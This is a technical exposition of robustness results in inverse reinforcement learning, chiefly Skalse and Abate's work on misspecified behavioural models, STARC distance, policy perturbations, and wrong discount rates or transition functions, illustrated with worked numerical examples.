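| If f meets condition 3, it tolerates no errors if and only if it confuses all reward functions in the same class | No direct counterpart |
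| If f is not robust to g but can produce every policy that g can, processing the data does not help | The same |

Simple counterexamples show why the results weaken. We can draw reward functions as points on a line, name each by its position, and set ε = 1.

### A wrong model can do better than the right one

Suppose f is P-robust to g, and g maps R₁ and R₂ to the same policy. By condition 2, f also maps some R₃ to that policy. By condition 1, R₃ is in the same class as both R₁ and R₂, so R₁ and R₂ are in the same class. Hence, in Skalse and Abate's words, "we can never gain anything from misspecification", since a learner that cannot identify the class with the right model cannot identify it with a wrong one.

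With a distance, a learner that wrongly assumes f can have a smaller worst-case error than one that correctly assumes g. Suppose the points are −1, 0 and 1, f gives each point a different policy, and g gives all three the policy f(0). When the policy comes from g, a learner that assumes f always infers 0, so its error is at most 1 and f is 1-robust to g. A learner that correctly assumes g could infer −1 when the truth is 1, which is an error of 2.

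The error can't be larger than that. In the proof above, R₃ is now within ε of both R₁ and R₂, so by the triangle inequality R₁ and R₂ are at most 2ε apart.

A plausible bias can have the same effect. Suppose a person's rewards in the three-action process are (1, 0.21, 0), (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 0.21), but she overlooks small benefits and always acts like a Boltzmann agent with rewards (1, 0, 0). A learner that doesn't model this bias infers (1, 0, 0), which is at most about 0.1 from the truth under STARC. A learner that models the bias can't distinguish the three cases, so it might infer (1, 0.21, 0) when the truth is (1, 0, 0.21), an error of about 0.2.

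Skalse and Abate call this result "somewhat pathological". The wrong model gives the learner no extra information. The learner whose model includes the bias could also return (1, 0, 0), the middle of its three candidates, but under the theory's assumptions it might return any of them. Which candidate an algorithm picks makes no difference under the binary definition, but it can double the error under the graded one.

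The 2ε limit also gives a quick way to rule out robustness. In the three-action process, an optimal agent behaves identically under reward functions almost 0.87 apart, so no assumed model can be ε-robust to this agent for any ε below 0.43. The exact threshold is 0.5, because the point halfway along the arc between two points on a circle is more than half their straight-line distance from each. Skalse and Abate use the same limit to argue against EPIC. The standard agents behave identically under some reward functions whose EPIC distance is almost 1, so no misspecified model can guarantee an EPIC error below 0.5 for them.

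### Robustness in one direction only

A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 is ORD-robust to an agent with β = 2, and vice versa. In general, P-robustness is symmetric between models f and g that have the same set of possible policies. Conditions 1 and 4 do not change when we swap f and g, and condition 2 holds both ways because the two sets of policies are the same. Condition 3 holds for g because g maps two reward functions to the same policy only if they are in the same class.

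For ε-robustness, that last step can fail. Consider four points and three policies, x, y and z:

| Reward function | −1.1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy under f | y | y | x | z |
| Policy under g | y | x | z | x |

Suppose the learner assumes f and the agent follows g. If the learner observes x, it infers 0 when the truth is −1 or 1. If it observes y, it infers −1.1 or −1 when the truth is −1.1. If it observes z, it infers 1 when the truth is 0. The error is never more than 1, and f maps only −1.1 and −1 to the same policy, so f is 1-robust to g. But g maps −1 and 1, which are 2 apart, to the same policy, so g is not 1-robust to f. Because the example includes −1.1, g can map two reward functions to the same policy and still produce all three policies.

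A learner that assumes g when the agent follows f also never makes an error larger than 1. Robustness fails in this reverse direction only because condition 3 requires the learner's error to be low when g is correct, and in that case it could be 2. Since g never produces the same behaviour for reward functions more than 2ε apart, it is always at least 2ε-robust to f.

Symmetry holds again if each model produces the same policy for two reward functions only when the distance between them is zero. Under STARC, this is true of the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, and both can produce every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. In the commuter's process, the smallest tolerable ε for a Boltzmann learner observing a causal-entropy agent was 0.085, so it must also be 0.085 for a causal-entropy learner observing a Boltzmann agent.

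### Errors that add up

The composition lemma lets us find every model that f tolerates by changing reward functions within their equivalence classes and then applying f. The same method does not always work in the graded case, where we allow any change t that moves each reward function by at most ε.

Suppose f gives the reward functions 0 and 1 the same policy and −1 a different one, and t moves −1 to 0 and leaves the other reward functions unchanged. Both f and t stay within the limit of 1, since 0 and 1 are 1 apart and t moves −1 by 1. But if an agent follows f∘t and its reward function is −1, it behaves as f predicts for both 0 and 1. The learner may therefore infer 1, which is an error of 2.

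If f confuses only reward functions at most δ apart, and t moves each reward function by at most ε, then f is (ε + δ)-robust to f∘t, provided that f∘t differs from f. Skalse and Abate state the case where δ = ε, in which f is 2ε-robust. When δ = 0, the result reduces to the exact characterisation, which covers Boltzmann and causal-entropy learners under STARC.

Conversely, if f is ε-robust to g, then g has the form f∘t for some t that moves each reward function by at most ε. The 2024 paper mistakenly denies this in a comment, which Skalse's doctoral thesis corrects to say that f can be 2ε-robust to a g that does not have this form. For example, with ε = 1, suppose f gives every point on the line a different policy, and the agent's policy at each point is the one f gives to the point 2 units to its right. Then f is 2-robust to this agent, but the agent's policies do not have the form f∘t for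 any t that moves points by at most 1.

Setting δ = 0 restores the composition rule, but a wrong model can still outperform the right one. This happens in the example with −1, 0 and 1, even though f doesn't confuse any rewards there.

Under the graded definition, errors can also add up when a person has several biases, so two errors of up to ε can produce an error of 2ε. Under the binary definition, a learner that tolerates t₁ and t₂ separately also tolerates both together, because applying one after the other still leaves every reward function in its class. In the three-action process, a bias that causes a STARC error of 0.1 turns the canonical form by 11.5 degrees. Ten such biases in the same direction would turn it by 115 degrees, for an error of 0.84. Biases can also cancel out, but a worst-case guarantee can't rely on that.

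### Failures that carry over

Suppose f is not ε-robust to g, even though f can produce every policy that g can. Skalse and Abate proved that h∘f is then not ε-robust to h∘g, where h is any way of processing the data, such as recording only the most frequent action in each state. If f(R₁) = g(R₂) for two reward functions that are too far apart, then h(f(R₁)) = h(g(R₂)), so the same pair is a counterexample after processing. The same is true if f(R₁) = f(R₂) for two reward functions that are too far apart. If f and g are the same model, then h∘f and h∘g are also the same, so there is still no misspecification to tolerate.

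This proof never adds distances, so it works for both definitions. It shows that discarding information cannot reduce the smallest tolerable ε. A negative result therefore still holds when information is discarded. For example, if a learner would go wrong even if it observed an agent's Q-values, it would also go wrong if it observed only a policy calculated from them.

The assumption about possible policies is necessary. A Boltzmann learner can't exactly fit a commuter who never cycles, but this may not matter if the learner is given only her most frequent action.

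### Ambiguity and tolerance

Skalse and Abate also proved that a model that meets condition 3 for P tolerates no misspecification if and only if it assigns the same policy to any two reward functions in the same class.

Suppose there are four reward functions in two classes of two, and f gives each one a different policy. An agent with any of these reward functions could follow either of the two policies that f gives to its class, and the learner would still infer the right class. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose the agent's policies. One of them is f itself, so f tolerates the other 15. If f gives the same policy to both reward functions in one class, only the other class allows a choice, so f tolerates 2² − 1 = 3 models. If f does this in both classes, it tolerates none.

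The lemma therefore suggests that, among models that meet condition 3, less ambiguous models tolerate more misspecification. The paper's commentary states that less ambiguous models are less robust, but this does not fit the lemma or the standard models. Under OPT, the optimality model is as ambiguous as condition 3 allows and tolerates no misspecification, while Skalse and Abate found in 2023 that the less ambiguous Boltzmann model was much more robust. Errors in the details a model records are harmless if those details are irrelevant to P.

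This lemma has no direct graded version, because "within ε" doesn't sort reward functions into classes that we could compare with the ones f confuses. The largest distance between reward functions that f confuses doesn't determine whether f tolerates any change to the agent's policies, even when that distance is as large as ε allows. Suppose ε is 1, and f confuses 0 and 1 but gives 0.5 a different policy. Then f tolerates an agent who follows the policy f(0) when her reward function is 0.5, because the learner infers 0 or 1 and is wrong by only 0.5. If we replace 0.5 with 3, the largest distance between confused reward functions is still 1, but f tolerates nothing, since any change to the agent's policies could cause an error of at least 2.

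### The case for keeping the binary definition

The binary definition, ORD-robustness, is equivalent to 0-robustness under STARC. Skalse and Abate keep it as a separate definition because it is easier to work with, gives stronger results that are easier to interpret, and "still captures most of what we care about in practice".

That last claim is convincing for positive results but less so for negative ones. If f is ORD-robust to g, the inferred policy order is exactly right, and no graded theorem could improve on that. But ORD-robustness fails whether the inferred order is slightly wrong or completely reversed, and most deviations from the standard models break it.

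The binary results are easier to interpret, especially the one about Boltzmann learners and optimal policies. But much of that result's breadth comes from using OPT, which does not depend on how an agent ranks suboptimal policies. The corresponding theorem for ORD is just as short, but the only misspecification it allows is a wrong β.

OPT provides a better reason to keep the binary definition, because it is difficult to turn into a useful distance. Any distance defines an equivalence if we treat reward functions at distance 0 as equivalent. Skalse and Abate point out that turning an equivalence into a distance is not always straightforward, unless we set the distance to 0 within a class and 1 between classes. That distance makes "within ε" transitive again for every ε below 1 and restores all the lost results, but the graded definition then adds nothing to the binary one.

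STARC is a much better option for ORD, but no distance that respects OPT can measure how much reward a mistake loses. Suppose the learner infers (0.99, 1, 0) in the three-action process and recommends the second action. If the true rewards are (1, 0.99, 0), this loses 0.01 per step. If they are (1, 0, 0), it loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible outcome. These two true reward functions have the same optimal policy, so the distance between them must be zero. By the triangle inequality, the inferred reward function is then equally far from both, so the distance is the same for a nearly harmless mistake and the worst possible one.

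## Small changes in the observed policy

With a distance between reward functions, we can ask whether a small error in the behavioural model always leads to a small error in the inferred reward function. If it did, we would not need a complete model of human biases, only some assurance that the biases never change behaviour by much. Skalse and Abate found a condition for this and proved that the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models do not meet it.

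### Perturbations and separation

To say that a change in behaviour is small, we need a distance d_Π between policies as well as a distance d between reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow any pseudometric, and the simplest choice is the Euclidean distance between two lists of action probabilities. A behavioural model g is a *δ-perturbation* of f if g differs from f and

d_Π(f(R), g(R)) ≤ δ for every reward function R.

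Suppose a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 in the three-action process always acts as if the first action earned 0.1 more than it does. This changes the probability of the first action by at most 0.025 and the whole policy by less than 0.04.

A model f is *ε-robust to δ-perturbation* if it is ε-robust to every δ-perturbation that produces only policies f can also produce. Checking every perturbation separately would be impossible, but a property of f alone settles the matter. The model f is *ε/δ-separating* if, for all R₁ and R₂,

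d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies d_Π(f(R₁), f(R₂)) > δ.

Separation means that similar policies can only come from similar reward functions, so an approximately correct policy is enough to infer an approximately correct reward function. Ordinary continuity is the converse property, that similar reward functions produce similar policies.

Skalse and Abate prove that f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if and only if f is ε/δ-separating. Suppose first that f is ε/δ-separating and g is a δ-perturbation of it. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then f(R₁) is within δ of f(R₂), because g(R₂) is. By separation, R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, which is condition 1 for ε-robustness. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two policies are at distance zero, so R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, which is condition 3. Conditions 2 and 4 hold because we consider only perturbations that differ from f and produce no new policies.

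Now suppose f is not separating. Then there are two reward functions R₁ and R₂ that are more than ε apart but have policies within δ of each other. Let g swap these two policies and agree with f everywhere else. Then g is a δ-perturbation of f and produces the same set of policies as f. But when an agent with reward function R₁ follows g, a learner that assumes f can infer R₂, so its error can exceed ε.

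Skalse and Abate's proof does not cover the case where f gives R₁ and R₂ the same policy, so that the exchange changes nothing. Such an f fails condition 3, so it is not ε-robust to any model. The theorem still holds if there is at least one perturbation to test, but sometimes there is none. In the three-action process, an optimal agent that divides its choices equally between the best actions has only seven possible policies, and no two of them are closer than about 0.41. For any smaller δ, no perturbation can stay within those seven policies. The optimality model is then vacuously robust to all such perturbations, even though it gives the same policy to reward functions almost 0.87 apart. Requiring condition 3 separately repairs the theorem.

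### No continuous model separates reward functions

Skalse and Abate proved that, under the STARC distance, no continuous behavioural model is ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. The Boltzmann and causal-entropy models are continuous, so an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead a learner using either model to reverse the policy order completely. The theorem covers the Euclidean distance between policies and any other distance that is small whenever the Euclidean distance is small.

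The proof starts with any non-trivial reward function R and a small positive number λ. As λ shrinks, λR and −λR become arbitrarily close in Euclidean distance. Their policies also approach each other, because the policy depends continuously on the reward. But the STARC distance between λR and −λR stays at 1, because the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

In a process with one state and two actions, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 and rewards (0.01, −0.01) takes the first action with probability 0.505. If we swap the rewards, the probability is 0.495. A bias that shifts the agent's behaviour by one percentage point can therefore make the learner infer the opposite preference, at a STARC distance of 1 from the true reward. With rewards a hundred times smaller, a shift of one hundredth of a percentage point is enough.

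The longer paper by Skalse and Abate adds that any other sound and complete distance has the same problem, except that the limit on ε becomes the smallest distance between any two opposite reward functions.

The exact characterisation of what a Boltzmann learner tolerates suggests that small changes in the observed policy could cause problems. Apart from transformations that preserve the policy order, the reward function can change by at most a fixed fraction of the length of its canonical form, so this limit shrinks to zero as the canonical form does. A δ-perturbation, however, can change the policy by the same amount for every reward function.

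### Why fixing the norm does not help

Skalse and Abate do not find the example with λR and −λR very worrying by itself, because real agents are unlikely to have reward functions so close to zero. They consider this the one negative result that assumptions about the true reward function could avoid. However, they proved that it is not enough to make the obvious assumption that every reward function has a fixed norm, or at least a minimum norm.

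The norm of R includes parts of the reward function that have no effect on the policy order. In the two-action process, adding the same constant to both rewards is potential shaping. The rewards (0.717, 0.697) and (0.697, 0.717) both have a norm of 1, but they give the same probabilities as before, 0.505 and 0.495, and their STARC distance is still 1. Almost all of their norm comes from the constant, and the rewards for the two actions differ by only 0.02.

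The general proof uses the same construction, starting with λC and −λC, where C is a canonical form, and adding the same potential-shaping term to both. Canonical forms are orthogonal to shaping terms, so the two sums have equal norms, and we can choose the shaping term to set that norm to any fixed number c. As λ shrinks, the sums approach each other, but they still rank policies in opposite orders.

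### Limiting the part of the reward that matters

Fixing the norm of R fails because the norm also depends on parts of R that don't affect the policy order. We can instead limit the norm of the canonical form c(R), which leaves those parts out. We derive the result below from standard facts about compact sets rather than quoting a theorem from Skalse and Abate.

Suppose the true reward function and every reward function the learner might infer satisfy

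ρ ≤ ‖c(R)‖ ≤ M, with ρ > 0.

Then for every ε above 0 there is some δ above 0 for which the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models are ε/δ-separating.

Both models give R and c(R) the same policy, so we only need to consider canonical forms. Those with norms between ρ and M form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space, so the set is compact. This set excludes zero, so the STARC distance is continuous on it, and the pairs of canonical forms with STARC distance at least ε also form a compact set. The Euclidean distance between the two policies varies continuously over these pairs. It is never zero, because these models give two reward functions the same policy only when the STARC distance between them is zero. A continuous function on a compact set has a minimum, so the two policies are always at least some m > 0 apart, and any δ below m will do.

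In the two-action process with β = 1, we can calculate δ exactly. If the canonical form is (x, −x), the probability of the first action is (1 + tanh x)/2. Suppose |x| is always at least ρ. An agent who prefers the first action takes it with probability at least (1 + tanh ρ)/2, and one who prefers the second takes the first with probability at most (1 − tanh ρ)/2. A reversal therefore requires the probability to shift by at least tanh ρ, which is about one percentage point for ρ = 0.01 and about 76 points for ρ = 1.

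This process needs no upper limit M, because larger rewards only move the two kinds of agent further apart. With three actions, the upper limit matters. The rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) have a STARC distance of 0.5, which stays the same when both are multiplied by 20. But after that multiplication, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes the first action more than 99.99 per cent of the time in both cases, and the two policies are less than 0.0001 apart. As rewards grow, the agent's behaviour becomes nearly optimal, so it reveals little about how the agent ranks the actions it avoids.

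The commuter's original rewards already have this problem. Each blunder on the platform earns −20, and a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 almost never makes one. Changing the reward for one blunder to −10 gives a reward function at a STARC distance of 0.21 from the original, but she would still make that blunder on less than one in a million visits to the platform, and only about once in seven million journeys.

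Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result with explicit constants. They studied agents who maximise reward minus a penalty for predictable behaviour, which includes the causal-entropy model, and assumed that the possible reward functions form a compact set. Let D be the Euclidean distance between two reward functions after removing potential shaping, without any rescaling. Let L be the amount the agent loses under one reward function by following the best policy for the other, including the penalty. Then

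(σ/2) · D² ≤ L ≤ D²/(2η),

where σ and η are positive constants. If the demonstrator's policy is nearly optimal under the inferred reward function, L is small, so D must be small as well.

Their set of reward functions can include zero, because D does not involve rescaling. We again need a minimum size ρ to bound the direction of the reward function too. If D is less than ρ, the angle between the two reward functions is at most arcsin(D/ρ), so the same absolute error allows a larger angle when ρ is small.

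The upper and lower constants can be far apart. For the causal-entropy model, their ratio includes the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2BH/α), where |A| is the number of actions, H = 1/(1 − γ), and B is the largest possible reward in absolute value. With three actions, γ = 0.9 and B = α, these two factors alone multiply to more than 10¹⁴. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this worst-case bound might be improved, and that it gets worse as the agent becomes more deterministic. They also assume that every policy visits every state, but the commuter never visits the platform if she always takes the direct train.

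### Estimating a policy from a finite sample

Skalse and Abate say perturbations matter partly because data are finite, so an estimated policy differs slightly from the true one even when the behavioural model is correct.

In the two-action process, the learner infers the right order if the agent takes her preferred action more often than the other in the sample. The table gives the approximate number of observations needed for at least a 95 per cent chance of this.

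| Rewards | Probability of the preferred action | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.88 | 3 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.55 | 270 |
| (0.01, −0.01) | 0.505 | 27,000 |

Once the rewards are small, making them ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as much data. For any particular agent that is not completely indifferent, a large enough sample will reveal the right order. The negative theorem shows that no single sample size works for every agent, but one does exist if we know that the rewards are at least ρ in size.

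The known limit also means that no permitted agent's probabilities can fall between (1 − tanh ρ)/2 and (1 + tanh ρ)/2. A sampled frequency can still fall in this gap, and then no permitted reward function fits it exactly. A learner that picks the closest fit is right as long as the frequency is off by less than (tanh ρ)/2.

The learner can also check how reliable its answer is after seeing the data. Suppose it knows that the observed probability of the first action is within δ of what its model predicts for the true rewards. If the observed probability is above 0.5 + δ, the agent must prefer the first action. If it is within δ of 0.5, the agent could prefer either action, and the learner can report this instead of choosing one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach to a related problem. It estimates the policy from action frequencies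 and keeps every reward function that fits at least one policy within the margin of error. It focuses mainly on how even small sampling errors can hide the simplicity of the true reward function, such as when most of its entries are zero.

Rare actions cause a different difficulty, because a small sample may miss them. A Boltzmann commuter cycles on about 4 per cent of her journeys, so a sample of 20 journeys has a 46 per cent chance of including no cycling. The estimated probability of cycling is then zero, which violates condition 2, so perturbation robustness does not cover such cases.

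Even when the estimated probability of a rare action is not zero, a small error in it can have a large effect on the inferred reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in the inferred reward function by the error in the estimated Q-values plus the error in the logarithms of the action probabilities, which it multiplies by 1/(1 − γ) and by factors for how well the data cover the relevant states and actions. Mistaking a probability of 0.001 for 0.002 changes its logarithm as much as mistaking 0.25 for 0.5. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats how policy error leads to reward error as a separate problem, and proves finite-sample guarantees for a learner that first estimates the policy and then reconstructs the reward function.

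Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees improve slowly with more data. The number of demonstrations required grows as 1/L², where L is the loss from their inequality. Since D is at most proportional to the square root of L, halving the guaranteed limit on D takes about sixteen times as many demonstrations. The guarantees also cover a demonstrator who is not exactly optimal under the assumed model, but with an added error term that more data does not remove.

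More informative data can help more than a larger sample. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which it observes the demonstrator. The more the demonstrator's optimal policy changes when part of the reward function changes, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs to estimate that part. If the policy does not change at all, the learner cannot estimate that part from any number of demonstrations in that environment.

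A learner that assumes optimality reacts differently to small changes. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) studies the set of reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal, and bounds how far this set can move when the policy or the transition function changes. For the policy, the bound depends only on which actions have a positive probability, because an optimal agent takes an action only if it is one of the best. Shifting an action's probability from 0.505 to 0.495 therefore makes no difference, but shifting it from 0 to 0.001 can change the set substantially, because an action that might have been bad must now be optimal. A learner that sees 100 choices has a 90 per cent chance of missing an action with a probability of 0.001.

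### Demonstrators who are nearly indifferent

The theorem's counterexamples all involve agents whose behaviour barely depends on their preferences overall. Being nearly indifferent between two particular actions is much less of a problem. In the three-action process, the rewards (1, 0.01, 0) and (1, 0, 0.01) rank the second and third actions in opposite orders, but the STARC distance between them is only 0.009 because the agent's strong preference for the first action dominates both canonical forms. The two-action process has no other preference, so the same small difference determines the whole order.

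If the agent really is nearly indifferent, ranking the actions in reverse order loses her little reward in absolute terms. With rewards of (0.01, −0.01), always taking the wrong action loses her 0.02 per step. STARC still gives this the largest possible error because it measures the loss relative to the most she could lose, which is also 0.02 per step.

But an agent can look indifferent even when a lot is at stake. A Boltzmann agent with β = 0.01 and rewards (1, −1) takes the first action with probability 0.505, just like an agent with β = 1 and rewards (0.01, −0.01). She cares a hundred times as much about the outcome but chooses a hundred times less carefully. A learner that wrongly assumes β = 1 still infers the right order of the rewards, but a bias of one percentage point toward the second action would reverse it. Acting on the inferred rewards would then lose her 2 per step, compared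 with 0.02 for the other agent.

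## A wrong discount rate or a wrong transition model

An IRL learner must assume a discount rate and a transition function before it can infer a reward, and either assumption can be wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how quickly people discount future rewards vary fairly widely across studies. A wrong β affects only the scale of the inferred rewards, but even the smallest error in the discount rate or the transition function can change which policies look optimal. With a distance between reward functions, we can also measure how large the resulting error is.

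### The two theorems

In their 2024 conference paper, Skalse and Abate proved graded versions of their binary theorems about these two errors under the same conditions, which all three standard models meet. Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate γ_L, the agent has a different rate γ_A, and the agent's actions can affect which state comes next. If potential shaping at a model's own discount rate never changes its policies, the learner's model is not ε-robust to the agent's for any ε below 0.5.

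The same is true if the learner's transition function is wrong for even one action in one state, provided that S'-redistribution under a model's own transition function never changes its policies. Neither theorem depends on the size of the error.

The STARC distance depends on a discount rate, γ_D, and a transition function. The theorems hold whether we set these to the learner's values, the agent's or some others. They also rule out almost any useful guarantee, because a learner could guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by always returning a reward of zero.

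### Where 0.5 comes from

For the discount rate, the proof uses a reward function T that consists only of potential shaping at the learner's rate:

T(s, a, s') = γ_L Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [ γ_D Φ(s') − Φ(s) ] + (γ_L − γ_D) Φ(s').

The part in square brackets is potential shaping at γ_D, so it doesn't change the policy order at that rate. The remaining term is a bonus of (γ_L − γ_D)Φ(s') for entering state s'. If the agent's actions influence the next state, we can choose Φ so that this bonus makes some policies better than others. T and −T then rank all policies in opposite orders at γ_D, so the distance between them is 1. But the learner's model assigns both the same policy that it assigns to a reward of zero.

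If γ_D differs from γ_L, condition 3 fails for every ε below 1, because the learner's model does not distinguish between two reward functions at distance 1. The model is then not ε-robust to anything for any such ε.

If γ_D equals γ_L, it must differ from γ_A, so we construct T from the agent's rate instead. The agent behaves identically whether its reward function is T or −T. Whatever reward function the learner infers, its distances to T and −T add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5.

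The proof for transition functions has the same structure. There, T has an average reward of zero for every state and action under one transition function, but not under the other.

For the three standard models, we can raise the limit from 0.5 to 1, because each can produce the same policies at any discount rate. Suppose γ_D equals γ_L, and the agent follows the policy that the learner's model assigns to T. Some reward function R leads the agent to follow this policy, and so does R − kT for any number k, because adding multiples of T does not change the agent's behaviour. The learner may infer T from this policy. As k grows, the direction of R − kT approaches the opposite of T's, and the distance between the two reward functions approaches 1. The same argument works for transition functions.

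### A route through a third state

Skalse and Abate illustrate the discount result with three states. The agent starts at s₀ and can go to s₂ either directly or through s₁. Suppose the step from s₀ to s₁ earns 1 and every other step earns 0. Going through s₁ is then better by 1 at any discount rate.

Suppose the agent's discount rate is 0.91 but the learner uses 0.90. The true reward function still fits the agent's behaviour at the wrong rate, because the only reward comes on the first step. But the learner can add potential shaping at 0.90. A potential of x at s₁ raises the reward for the step to s₁ by 0.9x and lowers the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂ by x. These changes cancel at a discount rate of 0.90, but at 0.91 they change the value of going through s₁ by 0.9x − 0.91x = −0.01x.

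| x | Reward for s₀ to s₁ | Reward for s₁ to s₂ | Advantage of s₁ at 0.90 | Advantage of s₁ at 0.91 | STARC distance from the truth at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 46 | −50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 91 | −100 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 181 | −200 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The distance jumps because the agent has only one decision to make. A reward function can rank s₁ above the direct route, below it or equal to it, and no other policy orders are possible.

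The order reverses only if x exceeds 100. If the learner's rate were 0.909, x would have to exceed 1,000. In general, x must exceed the true advantage divided by the error in the discount rate, so a small error reverses the order only if the inferred rewards include very large amounts that almost cancel.

### How much a limit on reward size helps

For a Boltzmann learner, we can calculate the error exactly. Let Q_h and V_h be the optimal Q-values and state values of the inferred reward function R_h at the learner's rate. Up to S'-redistribution,

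R_h(s, a) = [ Q_h(s, a) − γ_A E V_h(S') ] + (γ_A − γ_L) E V_h(S').

The part in square brackets is a reward function whose Q-values at the agent's rate are Q_h, so it predicts the agent's behaviour correctly and therefore has the true policy order. The error is the remaining term, a bonus of (γ_A − γ_L)V_h(s') for entering s'. When x is 200, V_h(s₁) is −200 and the bonus for entering s₁ is −2, which turns an advantage of 1 into −1.

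If every reward has magnitude at most M, every state value has magnitude at most M/(1 − γ_L), which limits the bonus. In the three-state example, suppose we know that the step from s₁ to s₂ earns between −10 and 10 and that the agent earns nothing after reaching s₂. The inferred advantage can then be wrong by at most 0.1, so the learner finds the right order whenever the true advantage is greater than 0.1.

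If the true advantage is only 0.05, the learner can still reverse it, and the STARC distance is still 1. An upper limit on rewards is therefore not enough to avoid the theorem, since the proof also works with tiny multiples of T. As with small changes in the observed policy, we also need a lower limit ρ on the norm of the canonical form. With both limits, the STARC error of a Boltzmann learner is at most a constant times |γ_A − γ_L| · M/ρ, so a small enough error in the discount rate causes only a small STARC error.

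Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the possible reward functions to exclude pairs like T and −T. They warn that this is not straightforward, because the true reward function has to be in the restricted set.

### The slippery grid

Their example for transition functions is a square grid that wraps around at its edges, with four actions: up, down, left and right. On dry ground, the agent moves one square in the direction it chooses. On slippery ground, it is equally likely to move in that direction or along either of the two neighbouring diagonals. If it chooses right, for example, it can move right, up-right or down-right.

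These two reward functions depend only on how the agent moves:

| Move | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On slippery ground, choosing right earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under R₁ and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under R₂. Choosing left earns −1 under both, and choosing up or down earns 0, so the STARC distance is 0. On dry ground the agent never moves diagonally, so choosing right earns 1 under R₁ and −1 under R₂, while choosing left earns −1 under R₁ and 1 under R₂. The STARC distance is then 1.

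Suppose an agent with reward function R₁ walks on dry ground, but the learner believes the ground is slippery. The learner sees that the agent prefers to go right and may infer R₂, which ranks all policies in the opposite order from R₁ on dry ground.

These rewards are small because the two transition functions are very different. If the agent slipped on only 1 per cent of its moves, moving diagonally right would have to earn 199 under R₂ to make up for the −1 for moving straight right. In general, the rewards needed are inversely proportional to the difference in probability.

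If two transition functions differ for every action in every state, reward functions that are equivalent under one can have any policy order under the other. If the transition functions differ for just one action in one state, we can still choose rewards so large that the policy order depends mainly on how often the agent takes that action there.

Many researchers use reward functions that depend only on state and action. This rules out R₂, but potential shaping then causes the same problem. Suppose the commuter makes her connection with probability 0.75, while the learner believes the probability is 0.76. Starting from a reward function that fits her behaviour and has the right policy order, we can subtract 120 from every reward on the platform. To compensate, we add the learner's expected discounted loss, 0.9 × 0.24 × 120 = 25.92, to the reward for changing trains. Her true expected discounted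 loss is 0.9 × 0.25 × 120 = 27, so changing trains is worth 1.08 less than it should be, which is enough to make the direct train look best.

### What became of the 2023 presumption

Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that small errors in these parameters would do little harm. This is right for any one reward function, because its ordering of policies changes gradually as the discount rate changes. For example, the shaped rewards with x = 200 favour the correct route at any discount rate below 0.905.

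But infinitely many reward functions fit, and however small the error in the discount rate, some of them are large enough to reverse the order. The graded theorems therefore refute the presumption as a guarantee for every reward function the learner might choose, though they do not show that a particular algorithm would make a large error.

In fact, a simple algorithm can avoid the error completely if we judge it by the agent's own discount rate and transition function. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit a causal-entropy policy. With α = 1 and a policy that does not change over time, it is

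r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(S')],

where ν can assign any number to each state. The discount rate and the transition function affect only the terms with ν. An algorithm that always sets ν to zero returns log π(a | s), which fits the agent's behaviour whatever the true discount rate and transition function are. Since a causal-entropy policy determines the policy order in its own environment, this reward function has exactly the right order there. For a Boltzmann agent, the reward function that gives the best action in each state a reward of 0 does the same.

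By this standard, large errors arise because the learner is free to choose ν. If we judge the result at a different discount rate, no choice of ν can always be right, because agents that behave identically can rank policies in opposite orders at that rate.

The formula also shows why the discount rate and the reward function are hard to infer together. The reward function log π(a | s) fits equally well at every discount rate, so behaviour in one environment contains no information about the rate unless we restrict the possible reward functions.

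Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes a common restriction, fixing the reward of one reference action in each state. Only one reward function then fits at a given discount rate, but there is still one for every rate. The restriction can also be a substantive assumption about the reward. In the three-state example, fixing the reward for going from s₁ to s₂ at its true value of 0 gives x = 0, while fixing it at −200 gives x = 200.

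### Using a learned reward function in a new environment

The algorithm that returns log π(a | s) gets the policy order right by rewarding actions according to how often the agent takes them. This adds nothing to imitation, and it may not work in a new environment. In the Boltzmann version, the commuter's inferred reward is 0 for changing trains and −0.9 for the direct train. If she made her connection only half the time, the direct train would be better by 0.2, but the inferred reward would still be higher for changing trains, because the inferred rewards reflect the old probability.

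No other way of choosing a reward function can guarantee success either, even if the behavioural model is correct. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate consider a learner that observes an agent in one environment to infer a reward function for another. If the transition functions differ, or if the discount rates differ and actions influence the next state in the new environment, the reward functions that fit any behaviour include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1.

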